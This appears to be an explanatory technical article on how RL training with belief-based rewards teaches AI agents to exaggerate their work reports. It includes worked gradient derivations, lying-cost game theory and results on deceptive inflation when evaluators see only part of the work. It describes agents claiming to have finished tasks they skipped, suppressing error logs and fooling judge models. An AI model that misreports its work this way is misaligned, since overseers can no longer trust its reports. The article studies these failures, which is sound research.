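# How learning agents come to exaggerate when they are rewarded for being believed

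## An agent that reports to a human and is paid for being believed

Reinforcement learning is a way of training software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that it takes highly rewarded actions more often. Companies now use this method to train assistants that write code, search documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision. These assistants usually finish a task by writing an account of what they did. If the reward depends on what a person believes after reading it, training can lead the agent to exaggerate, even though nobody asked for a false account and the agent has no plan to mislead.

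*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary situation in which developers hand a task to a coding agent and later read its report instead of following each step. The report becomes the main account of what changed in the code and what the agent checked, and other agents that resume the work also rely on it. Yang and colleagues add that, in training, an evaluator rewards the report rather than the work if it gives credit for stated success without looking at the records behind it.

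### Ten failing tests

For example, a developer gives a coding assistant a single job, which is to repair a program that fails ten automatic tests until it passes them all. The assistant gets six of the tests to pass and then reports what share of the job is done. The developer is the human partner, who reads the report, forms a belief from it and acts on it or rates it. The partner cannot rerun the tests, perhaps because they need a server that only the assistant can reach.

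The true state, *s*, is the share of tests that now pass, here 0.6. The report, *m*, is the share the assistant states, from 0 to 1. The belief, *b*, is the partner's estimate of *s* after reading *m*. The reward, *R*, is the number the training process feeds back to the assistant. A naive partner believes the report, so *b* = *m*. A discounting partner expects some exaggeration, so *b* is lower than *m*.

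Misreporting means reporting something that differs from the true state or from the agent's own evidence. If the assistant never ran the last four tests and reports 1.0, it has misreported, even if all ten pass. Exaggeration is misreporting in the direction that the reward favours, and its size is *m* − *s*, the report minus the true state. If the true state is 0.6, a report of 0.9 exaggerates by 0.3.

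It helps to assume at first that the developer's behavior is fixed. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a learner faces an ordinary decision problem only while the other parties' behavior stays the same. Once the developer starts to learn how the assistant reports, the two are in a game, which is harder to analyze.

### Three ways to pay for the same report

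Suppose the six repairs are finished and the agent only has to choose its report, *m*. The trainer could reward the state itself, *R* = *s*. It could reward accuracy, for instance with *R* = −(*m* − *s*)², which is zero for a correct report and falls as the gap between *m* and *s* grows. Or it could reward what the partner comes to believe, *R* = *b*, which is a belief-dependent reward. With a naive partner, the three rewards have the following results.

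| Reward | Report 0.5 | Report 0.6 (true) | Report 0.8 | Report 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State, *s* | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy, −(*m* − *s*)² | −0.01 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Belief, *b* = *m* | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Exaggerating increases only the belief reward. Changing the report from 0.6 to 1.0 raises that reward by 0.4, lowers the accuracy reward by 0.16 and leaves the state reward unchanged.

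The other two rewards have problems too. The state reward is the same whatever the assistant reports, so nothing keeps the report accurate. The accuracy reward gives the highest reward to an assistant that repairs nothing and says so. Yang and colleagues note that an agent can describe unfinished work accurately and successful work wrongly, so a trainer who wants good repairs and a true account of them has to reward both.

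Rewarding the assistant for being believed also weakens its incentive to do the work. With a naive partner, a seventh repair adds no reward, because the assistant can claim seven out of ten without doing it. If taking longer reduces the reward, the assistant gets the most by stopping early and claiming all ten. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes real agents that skipped the trickier parts of large tasks and then claimed to have finished. Its tentative guess is that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded agents for skipping such parts without mentioning it. The essay is based on one researcher's experience, mostly with two Anthropic models, and doesn't count how often this happened.

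A trainer would choose such a reward mostly because the alternatives require someone to know *s*, and a trainer who knew *s* would have little need to ask. The belief reward differs from the state reward only because of what the partner cannot see. If the partner could rerun the tests, *b* would equal *s* and the two rewards would be the same.

The partner can also be another model. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that learned from the scores of a second model, which judged each answer against a list of criteria. As training went on, the first model increasingly claimed that its answers met the criteria, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the question asked for, and the judge could still score those answers highly. To measure the effect, the researchers regraded such answers with an instruction to give no credit for the claim alone and to quote supporting text for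 each criterion.

Even an automatic checker can reward unsupported claims. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) considers a model that must judge whether a program is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it can supply an input on which the program fails, and a checker can confirm the failure. But no set of tests can confirm the answer "correct" in general, since tests can reveal faults but not prove their absence. A reward based on tests therefore rewards "correct" on every faulty program whose fault the tests miss. Before reinforcement learning, one of the paper's code models found a valid failing input in 73.5% of its attempts. If both verdicts earned one point, an honest attempt on a faulty program would earn 0.735 on average, while an unsupported "correct" would earn 1 whenever the tests missed the fault.

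### How a reward becomes a habit

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview of the field, defines a policy as the rule an agent uses to pick its next action. For the coding assistant, the policy includes a probability for each report it might write after six repairs. Exploration means trying actions other than the one that currently looks best. In one simple method from the book, the agent takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with some small probability. A language model doesn't need this method because it draws its words from a probability distribution, so it writes different reports on different tries. Some exploration is essential because the assistant can't be rewarded for a report it never writes.

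A policy gradient method then adjusts the agent's parameters, the internal numbers that fix those probabilities, to raise the average reward. In the version Bottman and Oblomkov use, the model answers the same question several times, and the update makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely. When the agent is rewarded for being believed and its partner is naive, those answers are the higher claims.

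A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how developers then turn it into an assistant. They train it on examples of questions and answers, then collect people's choices between alternative answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score any text by how much people would prefer it. Finally, they train the assistant against those scores with reinforcement learning, which gives the method its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert warns that the score at best approximates what people want, and that training against it too hard gives bad results. If the people who compared work reports could not check them and preferred the ones that announced success, the reward model would learn that preference and apply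 it throughout the reinforcement learning.

A newer method replaces the reward model with a program that verifies the result, such as a test suite. It would work well for the ten repairs, but it wouldn't check the assistant's one-sentence summary of them unless somebody compared that summary with the test results.

The problem is nearly as old as the method. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) replaced the reward that the environment normally supplies with the judgements of a human overseer, who compared short stretches of behaviour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which presented the work to a general audience, showed a simulated figure that learned to backflip from about 900 such judgements. It also showed a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping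 it. The researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. The robot sent no message, and nothing suggests that it had any notion of an audience. Hand positions that looked like a grasp became more common because they earned approval.

The failure there came from partial observability, because the judge saw only part of what happened. In textbooks such as Murphy's, the term usually means that the agent sees only part of its world, like a robot in a maze. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this arrangement, with an agent that sees the full state and a human who rates it from limited observations. In its opening example, an assistant installs software and can suppress the error messages. A person who assumes that a clean log means success prefers the run with the hidden error, and training then favours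 hiding errors. Lang and colleagues deliberately leave out one further complication, an AI system that tells people directly how its actions turned out. The assistant with the ten tests does this, and its partner sees only a sentence that the assistant wrote.

### Neighbouring failures

Press coverage tends to call this lying rather than exaggeration. Nolan (2026), for example, wrote in the *Fortune* article *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* that some agents appear to be lying about their work. But a false work report can have several causes, which call for different remedies.

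The assistant may report 0.7 because it misread the test log and counted seven passes instead of six. Honest errors like this should fall on both sides of the truth, but in at least one check of real reports, the errors did not. *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build other agents, found nine final reports that the record did not support, and all nine claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, and the imbalance alone does not prove that reward caused it. People announce success more readily than failure, and a model that learned from their writing could do the same before it was ever rewarded.

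*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes overclaiming from hallucination by whether a false statement conflicts with the agent's own records. Overclaiming means stating that work was done when the agent's record shows otherwise, so the agent already has the evidence against its claim. Hallucination means producing false statements about the world or a supplied text. A hallucinated historical date, for example, conflicts with facts that the model may never have had.

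Sycophancy, or echoing a view the user has expressed, is closely related to exaggeration, since approval from human raters can produce both. But the two can move a report in opposite directions. If the developer writes, "I doubt you fixed more than two," a sycophantic assistant would lower its report towards 0.2, while one that had learned to exaggerate would still report a high number. Smyth and colleagues separate the two by giving their agents prompts that express no view.

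An assistant may also misreport because somebody told it to, or because its task leaves no other way to succeed. Removing the instruction should then remove the false report, but the assistant's beliefs about its grader complicate this test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gave versions of a model opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewarded finishing the task or honesty. A version from early in reinforcement learning behaved much the same either way. A late version broke its promises in 9% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, far less often than when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. The late version was responding to what it believed would be rewarded, which is more than a fixed habit of claiming too much.

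The most serious confusion is with deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training to protect a hidden goal. In *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes this from deception in general, which he defines as knowingly giving people false or misleading information. His example is an AI that earns reward whenever the balance of a real bank account rises, and that might learn to send fraudulent emails to trick strangers into wiring money. Those emails would be deliberate lies, but the AI could send them without having a secret aim or knowing that it is an AI in training, both of which deceptive alignment requires.

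Exaggeration learned from reward may not fit even Byrnes's broader category, because the mechanism doesn't require the system to know that its claims are false. He applies the same condition to sycophancy, which he counts as deception only when the system knows that what it tells people is false. One reader's comment beneath the post describes a case very similar to the ten tests. Raters score a system's reports on its own activity and consistently prefer the polite ones. Eventually the reports become so smooth that the raters can hardly find a sign of trouble in them, even though the system has no strategy.

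The two explanations also predict different responses to retraining. An exaggerating assistant should gradually lose the habit if it is retrained with a reward for accuracy. A deceptively aligned one would report accurately for as long as that helped it through training, so its good behaviour there would be weak evidence of how it would behave later. Redwood Research's essay attributes the overselling it describes to a jumble of learned tendencies rather than a coherent hidden goal, but still treats it as a serious fault.

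### What the evidence has to settle

The table shows that exaggeration earns more reward when the reward depends on being believed, but not that training on this reward produces exaggeration. Training might fail to find the higher claims, or another part of it might suppress them. A model may also lean towards good news from the start, so a test of the reward's effect should compare the same agent before and after training, or under two different rewards.

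If exaggeration does appear, its size affects whether anyone is misled. An assistant that rounds 0.6 up to 0.65 is a nuisance. Even if the assistant adds 0.2, a discounting partner who knows this can subtract 0.2 and reach a correct belief. But if the assistant always reports 1.0, the partner can't correct for the exaggeration, because six repairs and ten repairs produce the same message.

This mechanism may explain what deployed systems do, but that is the hardest thing to establish. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions, and Smyth and colleagues cite its finding that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes in which agent and developer were at odds. Researchers can identify a false report from session logs, but they can't tell from the logs which rewards the model received in training, and other pressures could contribute. Redwood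 Research's essay mentions two, a penalty on long outputs and the risk of failing a task by running out of room for text. Either could teach an agent to stop early, but neither explains by itself why the agent would then claim to have finished.

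## How gradient updates push reports upward

Whether training leads the assistant with six repairs to claim all ten depends on the update rule, which uses only the reports the assistant happens to write and the rewards they receive. The derivation below is an original illustration, not an experimental result, and uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Economists have solved similar problems, and their theorems help show which features of the derivation hold more generally.

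### A report that drifts

The true state is again *s* = 0.6. Suppose the assistant draws its report *m* from a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean *s* + *d* and standard deviation 0.1. The parameter *d* is the average exaggeration, and it is the only thing training can change. Because *d* starts at 0, early reports scatter evenly around the truth, and about two thirds fall between 0.5 and 0.7.

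With a naive partner and a reward equal to belief, *R* = *b* = *m*, and the average reward is 0.6 + *d*. The gradient, the rate at which the average reward rises with *d*, is 1 at every value of *d*. Each update adds the gradient times a small step size to *d*. With a step size of 0.1, *d* grows by 0.1 per update, and the average report reaches 1.0 after four updates. On a scale with no top, *d* would grow without limit, and after ten updates the assistant would claim 160% of the job. On a real scale, claims accumulate at the maximum of 1.0. For an assistant with only two repairs, *d* would grow at the same rate, because *s* does not appear in the gradient.

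### An estimate from samples

To compute that gradient exactly, a trainer would need a formula for how the partner's belief responds to a report. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to do without one. His REINFORCE algorithms change each parameter by a product of three factors:

step size × (reward − baseline) × slope of the log-probability of the output

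The slope gives the direction to move the parameter to make the output just produced more likely. The baseline is a reference level that must not depend on that output, such as an average of earlier rewards. Williams proved that, with a constant step size, the average update equals the step size times the true gradient. A single update can be far off, but the errors cancel over many updates.

For the bell curve, the slope is (*m* − *s* − *d*)/0.01, where 0.01 is the square of the standard deviation. With *d* = 0 and a baseline of 0.6, a report of 0.7 earns 0.1 more than the baseline and has a slope of 10, so the product is 1. A report of 0.5 earns 0.1 less than the baseline and has a slope of −10, so the product is also 1. The update makes the high report more likely and the low report less likely, and both changes raise *d*. Over the whole bell curve, the product averages exactly 1, which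 is the gradient computed above. Without the baseline, the same two reports would give 7 and −5, which still average 1, but the variance of the estimate over the whole curve would be 38 instead of 2.

This calculation uses the reward and the probability of the report, which the agent's parameters determine. It does not include what the partner believes or why. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows why the same holds for language models on long tasks. The probability of a whole run is a product of the agent's choice probabilities and the probabilities of the environment's responses. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not contain the agent's parameters. A partner who reads a report is part of the environment, so the terms for the partner's responses drop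 out too. In practice, the trainer only has to run the policy and observe the rewards (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

An assistant can therefore learn to exploit a person's trust without representing trust. A large language model may well represent its reader, but gradient updates can produce this behavior even if it doesn't.

The formula for language models is nearly the same as the one for bell curves. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives the language-model version, which multiplies each response's reward by the slope of its log-probability given the prompt, then averages the results over several responses to the same prompt. Lambert shows that the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. If "all ten tests pass" earns a high reward, the update makes each of its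 tokens more likely in that context.

### When lying has a price

Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, analyses a sender who wants a receiver to think highly of the sender's private information but is worse off for misrepresenting it. The reasons Kartik gives include penalties from random audits, the effort of falsifying accounts, and the dislike of lying that people show in experiments. For a coding assistant, the nearest equivalent is to compare its report with the test results occasionally and deduct more reward the larger the gap.

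Let the reward be *R* = *b* − (*c*/2)(*m* − *s*)², where *c* = 4 sets how steeply the penalty rises. With a naive partner and an average exaggeration of *d*, the average reward is 0.6 + *d* − 2*d*², less a constant 0.02 for the random scatter of the reports. The gradient, 1 − 4*d*, is positive when *d* is below 0.25 and negative when it is above, so the exaggeration settles at 1/*c* = 0.25 and the average report at 0.85. With a step size of 0.1, the first four updates move *d* from 0 to 0.1, 0.16, 0.196 and 0.218, each covering 40% of the remaining distance to 0.25.

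A penalty of this shape reduces exaggeration but never removes it. Overstating by 0.01 gains 0.01 and incurs a penalty of only 0.0002, so the agent still benefits from exaggerating slightly. Raising *c* to 10 reduces the exaggeration to 0.1, and even *c* = 100 leaves 0.01.

RLHF usually includes a penalty that resembles the lying cost above. Garrido-Merchán describes it as a limit on how far the trained policy may move from a reference policy, which is often the model before reinforcement learning. For two bell curves of equal width, the usual measure of that distance grows with the square of the gap between their means, so it has the same quadratic form as the lying cost. If the reference model reports accurately on average, the penalty therefore works as a lying cost. But if the reference model already overstates by 0.1, a penalty of the same strength lets the exaggeration settle at 0.35,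 because it keeps the assistant's reports close to the reference model's, whether or not those were accurate.

### A partner who corrects

Suppose the developer notices the pattern. After each update, they calculate the average exaggeration, *D*, and subtract it from the assistant's reports, so that *b* = *m* − *D*. One might expect this to remove the incentive to exaggerate.

The update rule still rewards exaggeration as before, because the developer subtracts the same amount from every claim, so raising a report by 0.1 still raises the belief by 0.1. Each update treats *D* as fixed, so the gradient remains 1 − 4*d* and the exaggeration still settles at 0.25. The average report is then 0.85, the developer subtracts 0.25, and the average belief is 0.6, which is correct. The assistant gains no extra belief by exaggerating but incurs a lying penalty of 0.125, which leaves it with a reward of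 0.475 (leaving out the 0.02 for scatter). It would have received 0.6 if it had reported the truth and the developer had taken its reports at face value. But the developer would now interpret a single honest report of 0.6 as 0.35, giving the assistant less than 0.475, and no small change in its reports would help either.

Kartik's theorems describe the same trap for people who reason perfectly. Almost every sender exaggerates, but the receiver expects this and adjusts for it, so nobody is systematically wrong. A sender who told the truth would therefore seem worse than they are. The agreement matters because Kartik's sender is fully rational, while the sender in the example blindly follows an update rule.

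*Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999) presents an older model with a similar structure, in which workers' pay in each period depends on how able they seem from their past performance. Workers put in extra effort to influence that assessment. Employers expect the effort and allow for it, but a worker who relaxed would look less able, so the effort continues even though it fools no one. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects errors in the mathematics and finds the results qualitatively the same. Unlike an assistant's exaggeration, though, the workers' extra effort produces something for the employer.

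### What the update leaves out

The agent can escape this trap by accounting for its partner's reaction. Garrido-Merchán writes the gradient for an agent facing another learner as the sum of the direct effect of the agent's parameters on its reward, with the other party held fixed, and the effect through the other party's response. In the example, the direct term is 1 − 4*d*. If the developer always subtracts the true average exaggeration, any increase in *d* raises *D* and lowers the belief by the same amount, so the response term is −1. The sum is −4*d*. An assistant that started at 0.25 would then move to 0.15, 0.09 and 0.054, and continue towards 0.

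The formulas that Shen and colleagues and Lambert give for language models contain only the direct term. Some methods for training several agents together approximate the missing term. In one that Garrido-Merchán describes, learning with opponent-learning awareness, an agent anticipates a single learning step by the other party. In our example, if the developer closes half of the gap between *D* and *d* at each step, anticipating that step changes the gradient to 0.5 − 4*d*, and the exaggeration settles at 0.125, half its previous value.

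A learning agent does not pick up the response term from experience either. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, study a learning sender whose receiver always responds optimally to the sender's current habits. The sender occasionally tries a different message. The receiver cannot tell this trial from an ordinary message and interprets it in the usual way. The sender therefore learns what the different message earns under the current interpretation, but not how the interpretation would change if that message became its habit.

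Most partners adjust more slowly than that receiver. Suppose the developer starts out naive and, at each update, moves *D* halfway towards the exaggeration in the previous round of reports.

| Update | Exaggeration, *d* | Correction, *D* | Average belief (truth 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.160 | 0.050 | 0.710 |
| 3 | 0.196 | 0.105 | 0.691 |
| 4 | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.667 |
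| 5 | 0.231 | 0.184 | 0.647 |

With a lying cost, the developer is misled for a while and then catches up. Without one, the exaggeration keeps rising by 0.1 at every update, the correction lags behind it, and the belief settles at 0.8, a permanent error of 0.2. Calvano and colleagues conjecture something similar for their own model but have not tested it. They suggest that a sender that learns faster than its receiver keeps adjusting to an outdated interpretation, and that its messages may become more and more extreme.

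Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) point out that traditional equilibrium analysis rules out false beliefs of this kind, because it assumes that each side already knows how the other behaves. A developer who is still learning how much to trust a new assistant doesn't know this yet, and may seldom learn it if the assistant changes every few months.

### The top of the scale and the unknown price

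The resting point of 0.25 also assumed that the scale has no top. Kartik notes of the 2007 paper that on such a scale, a receiver can work out the exact truth even if the penalty for lying is tiny, because the sender can always inflate a little further. In the example, with *c* = 1 the assistant would exaggerate by 1.0, and a developer who subtracted 1.0 would still be right on average.

If reports are capped at 1.0 and *c* = 4, assistants with eight, nine and ten repairs all report 1.0. If the three cases are equally common, a developer's best estimate after reading 1.0 is 0.9. An assistant with seven repairs then gains by exaggerating more, because its usual report of 0.95 earns 0.7 − 0.125 = 0.575, while a report of 1.0 earns 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.72. Assistants with fewer repairs therefore join the group claiming complete success, which makes the claim less informative. Kartik proves that when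 the truth can take any value on a bounded scale, some crowding at the top persists however heavily lying is penalized.

Kartik's receiver knows everything except the truth, including how costly lying is for the sender. A developer rarely knows this about an assistant. Suppose the example had two kinds of assistant, equally common and impossible to tell apart, one with *c* = 4 and the other with *c* = 20. They exaggerate by 0.25 and 0.05, so the developer subtracts the average, 0.15, from every report. If both have repaired six tests, the developer's estimate is 0.70 for the assistant that exaggerates more and 0.50 for the other, when the true value for both is 0.60. The developer's estimates are still correct on average, but the more accurate assistant gets less credit for the same work, and a customer comparing the two on this evidence would choose the one that exaggerates more.

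A developer who understands the problem has good reason to rely less on reports, since a high number may reflect either good work or lying that carries little penalty. Suppose the developer's belief rises by only 0.6 for each unit of report. The gradient becomes 0.6 − 4*d*, and the exaggeration falls to 0.15. Unlike subtracting a constant, this weakens the incentive to exaggerate, but it also makes the developer respond less to accurate reports of good work.

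### Saying "done" after a failure

Many reports have no scale. The assistant has failed at a task and either says "done" or admits the failure. Let π be the probability that it says "done". A false claim earns 1 if nobody checks it and −*L* if a check catches it, where *L* is the size of the penalty. Checks happen with probability *p*, and admitting the failure earns *r*. The average reward after a failure is then

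π[(1 − *p*) − *pL*] + (1 − π)*r*

Training adjusts the log-odds of π, the logarithm of π/(1 − π), which can take any value while π stays between 0 and 1. When the log-odds rise slightly, π rises at the rate π(1 − π), so the gradient in the log-odds is

π(1 − π)[(1 − *p*) − *pL* − *r*]

Williams works out the sampled update for this kind of yes-or-no unit. With no baseline and a step size of 1, a report of "done" changes the log-odds by (1 − π) times the reward, and an admission changes them by −π times the reward. Averaging over both answers gives the gradient above.

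The factor in front of the bracket is always positive, so the sign of the bracket determines whether false claims become more or less common. They become more common when *p*, the chance of catching a false claim, is below (1 − *r*)/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 0.5 and no reward for admitting failure (*r* = 0), that threshold is 2/3, so false claims still increase when a developer catches half of them. With *r* = 0.4 the threshold drops to 0.4, and catching half is enough to make false claims die out. Raising the penalty *L* to 2 and leaving *r* at 0 lowers the threshold to 1/3. A developer who examines 80% of the claims but recognises only half of the false ones has a *p* of 0.4.

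Checks can eliminate the false "done", whereas the squared penalty for lying could not eliminate the inflated percentage. This is because a yes-or-no report leaves no room for a small lie that is barely penalized. An assistant that admits a failure but describes the task as "nearly finished" is reporting on a scale again, where small exaggerations are possible. Experiments with language models are needed to show how well such incentives work outside the mathematical model.

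### The false claim has to occur first

Training can reward only the reports that the assistant writes, but when reports lie on a scale, small exaggerations can lead to large ones. At the start of the worked example, only about 0.6% of tries produce a report of 0.85 or more. The assistant doesn't need those rare reports to start exaggerating, because reports slightly above the truth are common and earn slightly more. Rewarding them shifts the bell curve upward, which makes slightly higher reports more likely.

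A false "done" has no such intermediate steps. If the assistant makes one in 1% of its failures and the trainer samples eight reports after each failure, 92% of these groups contain no false claim. All eight reports then earn the same reward, so a method that compares each report with the group's average learns nothing. For the same reason, the factor π(1 − π) makes the average gradient small when false claims are rare. With no checks, no reward for admission and a step size of 1, a false-claim rate that starts at 1% takes about 110 updates to reach 50%, and one that starts at 0.1% takes about 1,000. For most of that time, the assistant would look honest to a developer.

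The factor is just as small when the assistant almost always claims success after failing. If it says "done" after 99% of its failures, a trainer who raises *p* above the threshold reverses the gradient, but the gradient is about 25 times weaker than it would be at 50%. The assistant now rarely admits failure, so training has few honest reports to reward.

Reports can also go missing in current training methods because the copy of a model that generates the responses may differ slightly from the copy that the trainer updates. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* gives the standard correction, which weights each response by the ratio of its probabilities under the two copies. This correction assumes that the generating copy gives some probability to every response the updated copy could produce. It can make a rare report count for more, but it cannot supply one that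 was never generated.

### One reward for the work and the claim

Before writing its report, the assistant may spend an hour reading files, editing code and running tests, and then receive a single reward for all of it. Williams extended REINFORCE to such episodes by multiplying the final reward by the sum of the slopes from all steps. Shen and colleagues point out that every action therefore gets the same credit, whatever it contributed. If the assistant skips the hard part of a task, says "done" and earns more than the baseline, the update makes both the skipping and the claim more likely.

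Averaged over enough episodes, the update still follows the true gradient, so uniform credit mainly adds noise. The problem is that the true gradient itself favors false claims when they are rewarded. Suppose a naive partner never checks the work and gives a reward of 1 for every "done" and 0 for an admission. Let *q* be the probability that the assistant finishes the hard part, and π the probability that it says "done" when it hasn't. Finishing then earns 1 and not finishing earns π on average, so the advantage of doing the work is 1 − π. This advantage falls from 0.9 when false claims are rare (π = 0.1) to 0.1 when they are common (π = 0.9). If the extra time needed to finish also reduces the reward by 0.2, the advantage at π = 0.9 becomes negative and training starts to lower *q*. The assistant then leaves more tasks unfinished, which creates more opportunities for false claims to be rewarded.

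Assigning credit more precisely would not help much. One refinement that Shen and colleagues describe credits an action only with rewards that come after it. Here the only reward comes after the report, so every earlier action still receives full credit. Another refinement compares an action's result with the average result from the same situation, which separates credit for the work from credit for the claim. With the task unfinished and π = 0.1, saying "done" earns 0.9 more than the assistant's average from that point. The update correctly credits the claim with earning the reward, and so reinforces the false claim more reliably than before.

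The yes-or-no formula also gave the assistant a separate parameter for what it says after a failure. A language model uses largely the same parameters whether its tests passed or failed, so rewarding honest reports of success can also make it more likely to claim success after a failure. In the extreme case, a single probability of saying "done" covers both situations. Suppose that the assistant succeeds at 80% of its tasks, a check catches every false claim, the penalty *L* is 0.5 and admissions earn nothing. Saying "done" then earns 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 on average, so its probability keeps growing even though every false claim is punished. The penalty can affect false claims separately from true ones only to the extent that the model's parameters distinguish a failed task from a finished one.

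## What has been proved about feedback from people who see only part of the work

An example with invented numbers can show that exaggeration is rewarded in one case, but Lang and colleagues prove a result about every task in which an agent sees the whole situation, a person compares its runs from an incomplete record, and training finds the policy that those comparisons favour most. The result covers both RLHF and direct preference optimization, a related method that trains a model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

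### How an evaluator values a log

In their model, a run is a sequence of states, such as "drivers installed" followed by "second package failed". Each state has a reward for how good it really is for the human, and the rewards along the run add up to its true return, *G*. The human evaluator doesn't see the states, only the observation each one produces, such as a line in a log. Different states can produce the same line. From the log, the evaluator forms a belief, which gives a probability to every run that could have produced that log. The evaluator's estimate of the return, *Ĝ*, is the average of *G* over those runs, weighted by their probabilities.

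The paper's main example is the agent that can suppress error messages. It has to install Nvidia's graphics drivers and then CUDA, a programming toolkit that needs them. The drivers are worth 1 point. CUDA adds 10 points if the installation succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. Suppressing the errors from a failure subtracts a further *r* points, because the human would rather know about it. With *r* = 1, a visible failure has a true return of −4 and a hidden one −5.

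A run in which the agent installed the drivers and stopped is worth 1, and it leaves the same log as the hidden failure. An evaluator who thinks the two equally likely therefore values that log at −2.

RLHF asks the evaluator which of two runs is better. Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators usually choose the run with the higher estimate but sometimes make mistakes, and more often when the estimates are close:

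probability of choosing run 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*Ĝ*₁ − *Ĝ*₂)))

The number β sets how consistent the evaluator's choices are. With β = 1, the evaluator prefers the hidden failure to the visible one 88% of the time, because −2 is two points better than −4. An evaluator who saw everything would prefer it only 27% of the time.

The trainer then infers a return for each run from the choices. If evaluators saw every state, enough comparisons would reveal *G* up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. Standard RLHF assumes that they do see every state. Given the 88%, it therefore scores the hidden failure two points above the visible one, when the true return is one point lower. With unlimited comparisons it recovers *Ĝ* instead of *G*, so it selects the policy with the highest average estimate, *Ĵ*, which may not have the highest average true return, *J*. The proof requires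 that a given state always produces the same observation.

### Two ways to look better

A run's overestimation error is the amount by which the evaluator's estimate *Ĝ* exceeds *G*, and its underestimation error is the amount by which *Ĝ* falls below *G*. *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ are the respective averages of these errors over all the runs a policy produces.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its overestimation error *E*⁺ and its estimated return *Ĵ* are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows overjustification if its underestimation error *E*⁻ and its true return *J* are both lower. An overjustifying agent reduces how much the human underestimates its work, but it does worse work.

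In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the paper's authors, illustrated both behaviors to Filan with a child who has to clean the house but wants to play. Sweeping the dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Carrying the broom through the living room on every trip, so that the parents see it, is overjustification, because it takes longer and disturbs the parents while they watch television. Filan suggested that someone designing the next generation of agents might welcome the extra information despite the delay and disturbance.

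The choice of reference policy matters because any agent that does something useful leaves people less informed about phone numbers than an agent that recites the phone book, which is not deception. The theorem therefore uses a reference policy that maximises the true return but not the estimate. Compared with this reference, any policy that maximises the estimate but not the true return shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

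The proof is short. A run can't be overestimated and underestimated at once, so *Ĝ* − *G* always equals its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. Averaging over runs gives

*Ĵ* − *J* = *E*⁺ − *E*⁻

Moving from the reference policy to the one that RLHF favours raises the estimated return *Ĵ* and lowers the true return *J*, so the gap *Ĵ* − *J* grows. Since this gap equals *E*⁺ − *E*⁻, *E*⁺ must rise or *E*⁻ must fall. A rise in *E*⁺ together with a higher estimated return is called deceptive inflation, and a fall in *E*⁻ together with a lower true return is called overjustification.

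Overjustification is impossible if the evaluator never underestimates the reference policy. That policy's *E*⁻ is then already zero and can't fall, so by the same equation *E*⁺ has to rise. A naive partner who reads accurate reports is one such evaluator.

The paper leaves out agents that describe their own work, but its mathematics applies to a written report if the text counts as part of the state. Suppose the assistant with the ten tests can repair at most six, and the true return is the share it repairs. Repairing six and reporting 0.6 produces no error in either direction. Repairing none and reporting 1.0 raises the estimate to 1 and the overestimation error from 0 to 1, which is deceptive inflation. The theorem doesn't cover an assistant that repairs six and reports 1.0, even though it exaggerates by 0.4, because its true return doesn't depend on the report and is already as high as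 possible. The theorem covers this kind of exaggeration only if the human's own reward penalizes being misinformed, as *r* does in the installation example.

### The hidden error in numbers

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. The behaviour RLHF favours then depends on how likely the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is when the log ends after the driver installation.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True return | Estimate, suspicion 0.5 | Estimate, suspicion 0.9 |
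|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| installs CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| installs CUDA with errors suppressed | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

When suspicion is 0.5, suppressing errors has the highest estimate. Half of these runs fail, and the evaluator overestimates each failure by 3 points, so *E*⁺ is 1.5. This equals the agent's gain of 1.0 in the estimate plus the human's loss of 0.5 in true return, as the equation requires.

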